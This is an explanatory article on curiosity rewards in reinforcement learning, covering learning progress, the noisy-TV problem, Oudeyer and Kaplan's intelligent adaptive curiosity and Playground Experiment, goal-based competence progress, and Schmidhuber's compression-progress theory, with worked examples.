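# Learning-Progress and Compression-Progress Curiosity: Whether the Drive Fades or Spreads

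## Curiosity paid by improvement instead of surprise

Learning-progress curiosity is a way of making an artificial agent explore. The agent rewards itself whenever its model gets better at predicting what it will observe next. A close relative, compression-progress curiosity, rewards the agent for finding a shorter encoding of everything it has observed so far. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first scheme of this kind in 1991 to fix his own earlier scheme, and robotics researchers later built a version that splits a robot's experience into regions and tracks progress in each. All of these rewards vanish where the agent has nothing left to learn, so it might eventually run out of curiosity, or it might move on to explore elsewhere.

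### Reward from outside and reward from within

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a single number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to get more reward over time. Later reward usually counts for less than immediate reward, by an amount that depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

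An agent's reward usually comes from outside it, such as points in a game or a reward for finishing a task. This external reward works well when it comes often. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives two standard cases where it does not: a maze that rewards the agent only at the exit, and a robot arm that has to complete a long sequence of actions before it receives any reward. An agent that begins by acting at random may never reach the reward, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

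Designers therefore add intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself from its own learning or observations. (The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains the difference with two students, one of whom does the mathematics homework out of interest and the other for the grade.) In most systems the two simply add up:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}},$$

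where the weight $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. The learning algorithm treats the sum like any other reward.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically ended up reaching it every time.

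### Reward for surprise, and the noisy TV

Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme rewarded surprise, the obvious choice. The intrinsic reward was the prediction error, the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent then observed. Schmidhuber explained in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) that this reward fades on its own. As the model learns from its mistakes, its error and the reward both fall, and the agent moves on to parts of the world that it still predicts badly.

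Burda and colleagues ran agents on 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward. In about three quarters of the Atari video games, the better of their two main variants scored more points than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated the longer the agent plays well, so surprise and score rise together. The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they received no penalty for it, because dying took them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suspect that game design partly explains these results, since a good game keeps showing something new to a player who does well.

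An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching random events, because its predictions of them never improve, so the reward never falls. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined television that shows static or changes channels at random. Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still found the goal consistently after a long enough run.

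Things other than a television can cause the same problem. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the example of moving leaves, whose every flutter an agent would have to predict pixel by pixel. They proposed measuring error only on features of the scene that the agent's actions affect. This solves the problem for leaves, but Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues point out in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) that it fails when the agent holds the television's remote control, because the agent's actions then set off the noise.

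Burda and colleagues note that the same persistent error and fixation occur even without randomness when the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too small for the job or the agent sees only part of the scene. Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme implicitly treated high error as a sign of room for improvement, which it isn't in any of these cases.

### Reward for improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 paper kept the predictive model and changed the payment. A second network estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and the agent earned reward in proportion to the change in that estimate, positive or negative. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly lawful, the model's error on the lawful part fell up to ten times faster than it did under random exploration. (Random exploration was the only rival, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the new reward gained over the 1990 one.)

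Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, set the two ideas side by side. Write $e(x \mid \theta_t)$ for the error that the model makes on event $x$ at time $t$, and $\theta_{t+1}$ for the same model after it has trained on that event. Then

$$r^{\text{error}}_t = e(x \mid \theta_t), \qquad r^{\text{progress}}_t = e(x \mid \theta_t) - e(x \mid \theta_{t+1}).$$

The first is the size of the mistake. The second is how much of the mistake went away.

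Suppose an agent can visit three places. The first has a toy with learnable behaviour, and the agent's prediction error there is 8 on the first visit, then 4, 2 and 1. The second has a screen of static, where the error is 6 on every visit. The third is a dark room where nothing happens and the error is always 0. Learning progress here is the fall in error since the previous visit to the same place, so it can't be measured on a first visit.

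| Visit | Toy: error reward | Toy: progress reward | Static: error reward | Static: progress reward | Dark room: error reward | Dark room: progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | none yet | 6 | none yet | 0 | none yet |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The formula above compares the model before and after training on a single visit. It would give the same 4, 2, 1 for the toy, booked one visit earlier.)

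Suppose an agent tries each place once and then always goes to the place that gave the highest reward on its last visit. With the error reward, it returns to the toy and gets 4, which is less than the 6 it got from the static, so it moves to the static and stays there for good. With the progress reward, once it has two visits to each place to compare, it picks the toy and stays while the rewards shrink. Each progress reward is a drop in error, and error cannot fall below zero, so the total over a lifetime has an upper limit.

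The static is as unpredictable as anything can be, while the dark room is perfectly predictable. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, uses nearly the same pair of examples and calls both boring because neither allows any further progress.

With real static, the error would vary around an average of 6 and be noisier than the table shows. An agent that compared single visits would measure progress of, say, 2 one time and −1 the next. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Hou and colleagues have since proposed one, which trains a second network to predict how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that expected error minus the actual present error, which averages out much of the noise.

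They tested it on Mountain Car, a simple driving task, with an added action that froze the true state and returned random numbers, like a remote control for a noisy TV. Without the noisy action, their agent covered 76.5% of the possible states, behind the best rival's 91.2%. With it, their agent led with 67.0%, against 61.0% for the next best. The method that measures error only on what the agent can affect fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Each figure averages only five runs, and the gap between the two leaders under noise is smaller than the spread between runs. Still, it makes sense that an agent rewarded for progress would trail the best rival without noise and do better than its rivals with it.

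### Mastery, irreducible error and boredom

The toy, the static and the dark room are each a domain, a set of situations whose patterns an agent can learn together. A whole video game or a branch of mathematics can also be a single domain.

In any domain, some of a learner's error may be irreducible, meaning that no further learning will remove it, either because of noise or because of the learner's own limits. Bhaskara and Wang likewise note that an ideal learner's irreducible error comes only from randomness, while a real, finite network's also includes whatever that network cannot learn. Irreducible error therefore depends on the learner. A small model may learn nothing from a recording of foreign speech that a larger model can learn to predict.

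An agent has mastered a domain when its error there has come down to this floor, which need not be zero. If its error on the toy stays at 1 from the fourth visit onward because a worn spring makes the toy slightly erratic, the agent has mastered the toy. It has mastered the dark room from the start.

In this literature, boredom means the loss of reward for a domain in which progress has stopped. The term doesn't describe how the agent feels. Progress can stop because the agent has mastered the domain, because the domain is unlearnable, or because the agent is stuck and has yet to find regularities that exist. The reward is zero in all three cases, so an observer can't tell them apart from the reward alone.

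Another approach is to reward the reducible part of the error directly. Bhaskara and Wang train a small network to estimate the floor and reward the agent with the present error minus that estimate. With a perfect estimate and a toy whose floor is 0, the agent would earn 8, 4, 2, 1 from the toy and nothing from the static, even on the first visit. This reward also fades at mastery. Roboticists have begun to use partial versions of this method. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) had simulated robot arms collect images for training a vision model and rewarded them for images that the model reconstructed badly. Adding raw prediction error about the effects of the arm's movements to the reward cut the vision model's final error by 6.8%. Adding only the part of that prediction error above its expected level cut it by 14.5%. The adjustment was meant to correct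 for large arm movements, which routinely produce large errors, rather than for noise, but in both cases an error that is always high is a poor guide to what the agent could learn.

### Two ways for the drive to fade

Psychologists have long described specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, as a state that ends once the person has the answer. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) distinguish this ending from having had enough of a whole topic, and add that people then look for new things to be curious about.

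A similar distinction applies to learning progress. Let $r_d(t)$ be the progress reward that domain $d$ would give at time $t$, and let $D(t)$ be the set of domains the agent can reach. Local fading means that $r_d(t)$ goes to zero as the agent keeps visiting $d$ and masters it. Complete fading means that the largest $r_d(t)$ over all of $D(t)$ goes to zero, so curiosity no longer drives the agent's behavior.

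If $D(t)$ is finite and never changes, and the agent visits each domain often enough, local fading in every domain amounts to complete fading. This happens to the agent with the toy, the static and the dark room. Its rewards from the toy are 4, 2, 1 and so on toward zero, and it never gets any reward from the static or the dark room.

Suppose a new toy is added to the room after every fourth visit, and the agent's errors on each toy are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first visit to each toy has no earlier error to compare with, and the next three earn progress rewards of 4, 2 and 1. Local fading occurs for every toy, but complete fading does not occur as long as new toys keep arriving, because each one brings new rewards.

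A progress reward cannot lead an agent to a domain it has never tried, because the agent has no record of error there to improve on. Something else has to produce the first visits. In Schmidhuber's 1991 system, the agent took a random action some of the time.

Hou and colleagues observed both kinds of fading in their experiments. Their smallest test had only two things to watch: a picture of a handwritten 0 that always led to the same picture, and a picture of a 1 that led to a random picture of another digit. The reward for both reached zero after about 150 steps, and because there was nothing else to watch, curiosity faded completely. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and very rare points, the reward decayed as the agent used up the part of the game it could reach. Around 20 million steps in, the agent entered a region it had not seen before, and the reward rose sharply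 again. Because the reward had already decayed by then, the result shows that curiosity revives when new territory appears, but it is much weaker evidence that curiosity led the agent there.

Even local fading is not guaranteed when the target keeps changing. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 intrinsic rewards on prediction tasks in which some targets were easy, some were pure noise and some drifted over time. With drifting targets, they write, "learning is never done". If an agent masters such a target and then turns to others, its error on that target grows, so it can make progress there again.

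## Learning progress in intelligent adaptive curiosity

The agent that chose among a toy, a screen of static and a dark room always knew which one it was facing, so it could compare each error with the previous one from the same place. A robot gets a continuous stream of sensor readings and motor commands without such labels, so it has to work out which moments belong together before it can measure progress. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) presented intelligent adaptive curiosity, a method that groups these moments as the robot explores. Several later systems build on it.

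### Comparing like with like

The simplest way to measure progress is to compare the robot's average error over the last few moments with its average error just before, regardless of what it was doing. Kaplan and Oudeyer tried this in 2003 on a robot with one activity, moving its head and predicting where bright points would appear. This method fails once the robot can do two things.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, imagine a robot in front of a television that shows static. With its eyes open the robot predicts badly, and with its eyes shut it predicts perfectly. Put the errors at 6 and 0, as for the static and the dark room earlier. Every time the robot shuts its eyes, its error drops by 6, which counts as progress of 6, although the robot has learned nothing. In another paper from 2004, Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, give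 the example of a wheeled robot that bumps into walls at random and then stops to look at one. (If the robot counts rises in error as losses, it gives the 6 back when it opens its eyes again, and a full cycle earns nothing. But the jumps from switching can still be larger than the reward for real improvement at either activity.)

Schmidhuber's 1991 system avoided this mistake by comparing errors only within the same state, which worked because its test world had few states. This isn't possible on a real robot, where two sets of sensor readings are never exactly equal. His system also compared the error on a single event just before and just after training on it, which fails with a predictor that learns by storing examples. Once the predictor has stored one random flicker of the static, its error on that flicker falls from 6 to 0, and the system counts the drop as a lot of learning. Oudeyer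 and colleagues instead score only predictions made before training on the event, and average the errors over many similar situations.

### Regions, each with its own predictor

At each time step $t$, the robot receives a list of sensor readings $S(t)$ and sends out a list of motor settings $M(t)$. The two lists joined end to end form the sensorimotor context $SM(t)$, from which the robot predicts the next readings, $S(t+1)$. It stores each context and the readings that followed as an example.

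At first a single region covers every possible context. When a region has collected 250 examples, the algorithm cuts it in two along one dimension, for instance by putting contexts with a sound frequency below some value on one side and the rest on the other. It picks the dimension $j$ and the cutting value $v$ that minimise

$$Q(j,v) = |A|\,\sigma(A) + |B|\,\sigma(B).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of examples after the cut, $|A|$ is the number of examples in $A$, and $\sigma(A)$ is the variance of their outcomes $S(t+1)$, which is the average squared distance from their mean. A good cut makes the outcomes within each set as similar as possible.

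Four examples might have sound frequencies 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and outcomes 5, 7, 0 and 0. A cut in the middle gives variances of 1 and 0, so $Q = 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 = 2$. Cutting off only the first example gives a $Q$ of about 32.7, and cutting off only the last gives 26. The algorithm cuts in the middle because that gives the lowest $Q$. Finding the exact best cut among hundreds of examples would take too long, so the algorithm tries evenly spaced values along each dimension, as Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) explain in *R-IAC*, their paper on a successor to the method.

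Every region has its own predictor, called an expert. In the experiments, the experts are nearest-neighbour predictors, which find the stored example closest to the current context and predict the same outcome. When a region splits, each half keeps the examples that fall within it and gets a new expert.

Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor, rather than using one predictor for everything and keeping the regions only for measuring progress. They did this to guard against forgetting, because a single learning system that moves from one activity to another tends to lose what it learned earlier. With separate predictors, practice at biting a toy cannot damage the predictions about looking around. The arrangement is also fast. They estimate that a robot with three million stored examples, about 34 days of activity for the robot in their second experiment, would need about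 17 comparisons to find the right region and 250 distance calculations to make a prediction.

### From errors to progress

*Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes curious robots of this type as having a lower loop that acts and updates the model and an upper loop that tracks progress and chooses what to try next. In intelligent adaptive curiosity, the upper loop needs only a list of past errors for each region.

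Each time the robot acts in a context that region $n$ covers, the region's expert makes a prediction, and the program adds the squared error $e_n(t)$ to the list. The time $t$ here counts only the region's own examples, so two neighbouring entries may lie hours apart on the clock. The program then smooths the list by averaging, and compares the present average with an earlier one:

$$\langle e_n(t)\rangle = \frac{1}{\theta+1}\sum_{i=0}^{\theta} e_n(t-i), \qquad L_n(t) = -\big(\langle e_n(t)\rangle - \langle e_n(t-\tau)\rangle\big).$$

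The smoothing parameter $\theta$ is typically 25, and the window $\tau$, which sets how far back the earlier average lies, is typically 15. The learning progress $L_n(t)$ is the negative of the change in mean error, so it is negative in a region where predictions are getting worse.

With $\theta = 2$ and $\tau = 2$, each average covers three errors and the estimate uses the last five, so the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

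| What is happening in the region | Last five errors, oldest first | Earlier mean | Latest mean | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is learning | 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Outcomes are random | 6, 7, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Predictions are getting worse | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| The robot has mastered the region | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the region where the robot is learning, the earlier mean is $(9+8+7)/3 = 8$ and the latest is $(7+3+2)/3 = 4$. The 7 is in both averages and cancels out. With the usual settings, the estimate uses the last 41 errors, of which the middle 11 cancel, so it compares the newest 15 with the oldest 15. The robot can therefore keep getting reward from a region for up to 40 examples after the error there has levelled off. When a region splits, both halves inherit the parent's list of errors, so the program can estimate progress in each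 half immediately.

### A rule that considers only the next step

To choose an action, the robot samples possible actions. Each one, combined with the current sensor readings, falls into a region, and its expected progress is the progress measured when that region last received an example. The robot takes the action with the highest expected progress. All actions in the same region have the same expected progress, so the robot chooses among them at random.

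The robot sometimes ignores the scores and acts at random, as Schmidhuber's 1991 agent did. Oudeyer and colleagues put the probability of a random action at 0.35 when describing the method and at 0.15 when reporting the first experiment.

Oudeyer and colleagues show how a standard learning algorithm could maximise the discounted sum of all future learning progress. In their experiments, though, the robot maximises only the reward it expects at the next step (a discount factor of 0), because they wanted to study their measure of progress without the side effects of a more complicated learning method.

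A robot that considers only the next step will not cross a dull corridor to reach a room full of things to learn, because the corridor offers no learning progress. Baranes and Oudeyer pointed out in 2009 that their successor to intelligent adaptive curiosity had the same limit, and that a robot would have to plan ahead to overcome it.

The rule also uses only the ranking of the scores. The robot chooses a region with progress of 0.001 over regions with none as reliably as it would choose a region with progress of 4. The reward can therefore shrink almost to nothing without the robot becoming visibly less active.

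### The toy that answered to sound

The first test was a computer simulation of a two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that responded to sound. At each step the robot set the speed of each wheel and the frequency of a tone between 0 and 1, and tried to predict how far away the toy would be next. Tones in the lowest third of the range made the toy move at random, so there was nothing to learn. Tones in the top third made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about 0. Tones in the middle third made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds in a complicated but learnable way. The robot had no information about these zones or about which of its three settings controlled the sound.

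For the first 250 steps the robot produced all kinds of tones equally often, because it had only one region and every action had the same score. Then it concentrated on tones from the easy zone, and after that on tones from the complex zone. It rarely made tones from the random zone after the first 250 steps.

The error records explain this order. The first split separated the easy situations from the random and complex ones. Error then fell sharply in the easy region and rose in the mixed region. Because progress was signed, the rise counted against the mixed region, whereas a robot rewarded for absolute progress, which counts losses as well as gains, would have been drawn to it. Occasional random actions kept adding examples to the mixed region until it split too, and only then could the program detect that error was falling for complex tones but not for random ones. When error in the easy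 region levelled off near zero, the complex region had the highest progress, so the robot moved there. It then split the complex region by wheel speed.

Oudeyer and colleagues compared the method with random action selection and with an error-maximiser. The error-maximiser used the same regions and experts but chose actions with the largest expected error, much like the 1990 scheme that rewarded surprise. Every 100 actions, they froze the robot's learning and tested its predictions on a separate set of situations from the complex zone.

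At first the random chooser learned fastest, because a third of its actions fell in the complex zone while the curious robot concentrated on the easy zone and the error-maximiser spent time in unlearnable situations. After about 3,000 actions the curious robot turned to the complex zone, spent 85% of its time there, and soon had much lower error than the random chooser. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues plotted, the curious robot's error levelled off at about 0.09 after about 5,000 actions, while the random chooser's levelled off at 0.096 after about 11,000.

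Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the curious robot learned the complex zone about 2.6 times as fast, on average, as the random chooser. The paper also reports a lower final error for the curious robot, but the gap in the plotted run is smaller than the standard deviation between that robot's runs (0.009), so the gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives no such averages for the error-maximiser.

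The curious robot learned faster than the random chooser partly because it practiced more in the complex zone. It probably also chose better wheel speeds within the zone, since by a rough count from the plotted run it needed only about 2,000 complex-zone examples to level off, while the random chooser needed about 3,700.

The advantage was smaller in a harder setting. Baranes and Oudeyer simulated a robot with two jointed arms and a camera on one of them. Depending on the angles of the four joints, the camera pointed at the other hand, at clouds drifting randomly past a window, or at a blank wall. Over 30 runs of 100,000 actions each, intelligent adaptive curiosity did only slightly better than random choice.

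They attributed the problem to the regions. The algorithm never stops splitting them, so the robot looks for progress in ever smaller areas. When a split divides a region that is good throughout, the robot goes to whichever half scores slightly higher and neglects the other.

Their successor, R-IAC, keeps the old large regions in play alongside the new small ones and places its cuts where they best separate high progress from low. It also replaces the winner-takes-all choice with a lottery. If $L_n$ is the progress in region $n$ and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest progress in any available region, the robot picks region $n$ with probability

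$$P_n = \frac{L_n - L_{\min}}{\sum_i (L_i - L_{\min})}.$$

Three regions with progress of 4, 3 and 0 would get probabilities of 4/7, 3/7 and 0. In the same two-armed test, R-IAC spent three times as long as the other methods with the hand close to the camera and learned to make much better predictions.

### The Playground Experiment

The simulated robot changed its focus only once, from the easy zone to the complex one. To see whether a robot would shift its focus more times, Oudeyer and colleagues put a real one, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and a toy it could bash.

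The AIBO could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite in the direction it was facing, but it could not walk. Five numbers controlled these movements: the two head angles, the strength and angle of the bash, and the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors reported whether the robot saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to learn to predict these readings from its movements. If it acted at random, hardly anything would happen, since a bash registers only when the robot strikes the right toy while looking at it.

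Each action took about a second, and the robot waited for the toys to come to rest before it acted again. This kept the world simple enough to learn within a day. It also meant that the robot could reach any situation with one action, so the one-step rule did not put it at a disadvantage.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot first did a bit of everything. Then it stopped biting and bashing and just moved its head. Next it bit in all directions, without regard to the biteable toy, and then bashed in a similar way. After that it looked closely around one of the toys, as though learning where the toy came into view and where it disappeared. It then bit the biteable toy, often successfully, and returned to this a little later. Finally, it bashed the bashable toy, also often successfully. In a similar run from 2004, Oudeyer and colleagues found that the robot at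 times performed such well-aimed actions 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

Nobody had programmed the robot to bite or bash the right toy, and nobody had set the order of the stages. Oudeyer and colleagues relate the order to the number of settings the robot must learn to handle: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

A single run on the real robot took many hours, so the researchers built a model of the playground to gather statistics. They recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, trained a prediction program on these records, and let the curiosity algorithm act on that program instead of the real mat. They ran this model 200 times and took nine measures from each run, most of them about which periods of concentrated activity occurred and in what order.

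- In 34% of the runs the whole sequence appeared: looking came first, and aimless biting and bashing each came before the well-aimed kind.
- In most runs the robot went from aimless to well-aimed actions for both biting and bashing, whether or not looking came first.
- In a large majority of runs the robot concentrated on biting before it concentrated on bashing.
- Every run had a period of regular successful biting, and 78% had a period of regular successful bashing.

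Oudeyer and colleagues regard 34% as high, given how many orders are possible. They report no playground runs with another kind of curiosity, such as the error-maximiser from the first experiment. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the order comes from rewarding progress and how much from the robot's body, which might make biting easier than bashing for any learner. In the 22% of runs without regular successful bashing, the robot may have run out of time, or it may have lost interest in bashing before it became good at it.

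### After the last skill

Oudeyer and colleagues use the term "progress niche" for a situation that currently offers the most progress. A niche depends on the robot's body, its surroundings and what it has learned so far, and it disappears as the robot learns to predict it. Both experiments show this local fading: the robot repeatedly left an activity when it stopped making progress there and took up another, usually harder one. The review *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) finds the same pattern across many studies, with learners concentrating on situations just beyond their skills for as long as they make progress.

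The records stop too early to show what happens when there is nothing harder left to learn. The simulation's chart of the robot's attention ends at 5,000 steps, about when the error in the complex zone levelled off. The 100 repetitions ran at least until learning levelled off, but Oudeyer and colleagues report only when that happened and how large the remaining error was. The detailed playground run ends soon after the robot becomes good at bashing, and none of the nine measures covers what the robot did after its last period of concentrated activity. Oudeyer and colleagues also suggest adding up a robot's learning progress over its lifetime to judge whether its development is open-ended, but they don't report that total for either experiment.

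Judging from the algorithm, the robot would probably keep moving once true learning progress was zero everywhere, but its choice of activities would depend on chance. It would favour whichever region's errors had happened to fall the most, and this would tend to be a region where errors are more random. The curiosity drive would then have faded completely, even though the robot would look as busy as before.

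The experiments also did not test whether a new toy would revive the robot's curiosity. The robot had the same two toys and the same five controls throughout, so its attention spread from easy to hard activities only within a set that the experimenters had chosen in advance.

### From predictions to goals

Intelligent adaptive curiosity rewards progress in knowledge, meaning better predictions of what an action will do. A robot can also make progress in competence, meaning it gets better at bringing about a result it has chosen. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* traces this distinction to a classification by Oudeyer and Kaplan. A robot can run out of progress to make in knowledge while it can still improve in competence. Suppose it throws a ball at a basket and correctly predicts each time that it will miss by ten centimetres. It has no prediction error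 left to reduce, but it still has to learn to hit the basket.

In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) moved the method from predictions to goals. They argue that a robot seeking better predictions may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. The older method also needs many examples in every part of the space of motor commands, which becomes impractical beyond about ten controls. In the new method, the robot picks a goal, such as a position for its hand, and searches for movements that reach it. The regions now divide the space of goals.

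For a robot arm, they measure competence at a goal as minus the remaining distance divided by the starting distance, so 0 means that the hand arrived and −1 that it got no closer. The interest of a region is the absolute change in competence over its last $\zeta$ attempts:

$$\text{interest} = \frac{\big|\,\text{sum over the older half} - \text{sum over the newer half}\,\big|}{\zeta}.$$

If four attempts score −0.9, −0.7, −0.3 and −0.1, the first two sum to −1.6 and the last two to −0.4, so the interest is $1.2/4 = 0.3$. The same scores in reverse order also give 0.3. Baranes and Oudeyer chose absolute progress so that a robot with a damaged arm would return to skills it had begun to lose. The robot picks its next goal from a region chosen at random, weighted by interest, in 70% of cases, from anywhere in 20%, and near a goal it has handled badly in a region of interest in 10%.

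They tested this on a simulated arm with 15 joints, whose goals could lie anywhere in an area more than nine times as large as the area it could reach. For a while the robot aimed almost entirely at places out of reach. The early cuts had left slivers of reachable space at the edges of large unreachable regions, so the average competence in those regions started high and then fell as the robot failed there. Because interest depended on the absolute value of progress, this fall made the regions interesting. The failures also helped the algorithm separate what the arm could reach from what it could not.

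The robot's interest falls to zero for positions its hand reaches reliably, and goals just beyond them become interesting. Its range expands until the arm can extend no further. But the designers had fixed the kind of goal in advance, since every goal was a hand position.

Later systems, some with very large sets of goals, mostly kept this approach. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that estimate absolute progress for groups of goals and use a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing attempts among options with uncertain payoffs, to practise where progress is high. One variant multiplies progress by the agent's failure rate to keep the agent from spending time on goals it has nearly mastered. If two goals both have estimated progress of 0.2, one the agent reaches 95% of the time scores 0.01, and one it reaches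 20% of the time scores 0.16.

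## Compression progress and boredom in Schmidhuber's theory

A robot running intelligent adaptive curiosity sorts its experience into regions so that it doesn't mistake a change of activity for learning. Schmidhuber's general theory of curiosity deals with the same problem by keeping everything. The agent stores its whole history, counts the bits it needs to encode that history, and earns a reward whenever a better encoding brings the count down. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, set the theory out in this form, and Schmidhuber expanded it a year later in *Driven by Compression Progress*. Four processes run side by side:

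- The agent records every observation, action and reward.
- It spends part of its computing time improving a compressor, a program that can rebuild the record from something shorter.
- Each time the compressor improves, the agent receives an intrinsic reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
- A controller, the part that chooses actions, uses reinforcement learning to collect as much of this reward as possible.

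The controller therefore looks for data that the compressor cannot shorten yet but soon will. (Schmidhuber doesn't think that storing everything is far-fetched. By his estimate, half the synapses in a human brain, at six bits each, could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second.)

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

An agent needs 1,000 bits to record 1,000 yes-or-no events directly. If it has a predictor that gets 990 of them right, it can discard the raw record and keep only the predictor and a list of the positions of the ten events the predictor gets wrong. Each position takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 100 bits.

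A predictor that gives probabilities does slightly better. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event the predictor gave probability $p$. An event predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.014 bits, and a surprise that had a 1% chance takes about 6.6. The 1,000 events then take about 81 bits in all. Compression can also help prediction, because a program much shorter than the history it rebuilds must have captured regularities in that history. If those regularities last, they help to predict what comes next.

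The predictor's own size has to count too. Schmidhuber (2010) points out in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that a model could otherwise score perfectly by storing the whole history without finding any pattern in it. Counting the predictor's size along with the corrections also handles the random flicker that caused problems for learners that store examples. Memorising the flicker removes its bits from the list of corrections but adds them to the predictor, so the total doesn't fall and the agent gets no reward.

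### The reward, in bits

Let $p$ be a program that outputs the history $h(\le t)$, meaning everything up to time $t$, and let $l(p)$ be its length in bits. The compressor's performance is

$$C_l(p, h(\le t)) = l(p),$$

and lower is better. The lowest possible value is the length of the shortest program that outputs the history, a quantity closely related to what mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method finds that program, so an agent usually can't be certain that it has nothing left to find.

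A second measure also counts $\tau$, the time the program takes to run:

$$C_{l\tau}(p, h(\le t)) = l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p, h(\le t)).$$

Under this measure, shortening a program by one bit improves its score as much as doubling its speed. Lower scores are better, so a 105-bit program that takes 16 steps, which scores 109, beats a 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps, which scores 110. An agent can therefore earn a reward for finding a longer explanation if it runs fast enough.

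The intrinsic reward is the old compressor's performance minus the new one's:

$$r_{\text{int}} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h),$$

where $h$ is the whole history so far, including the latest observation.

(The 2007 paper lists the new compressor first, which would turn every improvement into a penalty. The 2008 paper has the order right.)

Suppose an agent hears a melody of eight notes, each chosen from 16 pitches. Each note takes 4 bits to store, so one playing takes 32 bits and ten take 320. Once the compressor detects the repetition, it can store all ten playings in 50 bits, using 32 for one copy of the melody and, say, 18 for an instruction to repeat it a given number of times. Later it detects that the second half of the melody is the first half backwards. It can then store the ten playings in 44 bits, using 16 for half the melody, say 10 for an instruction to mirror it,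 and 18 for the repeat instruction.

| What happens | Notes in the history | Bits with the old compressor | Bits with the new compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has heard ten playings and found no pattern | 80 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| The compressor discovers the repetition | 80 | 320 | 50 | 270 |
| The compressor discovers the mirrored half | 80 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| The agent hears ten more playings | 160 | 44 | 44 | 0 |

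The last ten playings add nothing to the compressed length, because only the number in the repeat instruction changes. They also bring no reward, since they contain no new pattern to compress.

Both compressors in the formula have to encode the same history. Suppose 20 random notes, which take 80 bits to encode, arrive while the compressor is discovering the mirrored half. An agent that compared the old compressor on the old history (50 bits) with the new compressor on the new history (124 bits) would record a loss of 74 bits, even though it had learned something. On the longer history, the old compressor uses 130 bits and the new one 124, so the correct reward is 6 bits.

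Testing the compressor on the whole history also reveals forgetting, because measured progress then includes both its gains on recent data and its losses on old data. A robot that opens and shuts its eyes in front of a television earns no reward for doing so, since neither action improves compression of the whole history.

The reward depends on how much of the history a pattern covers, which oddly favors slower learners. If the agent had noticed the repetition after the second playing, it would have saved only 14 bits (64 minus 50), and later playings would have brought no further reward for that pattern. A slower learner gets 270 bits for the same discovery.

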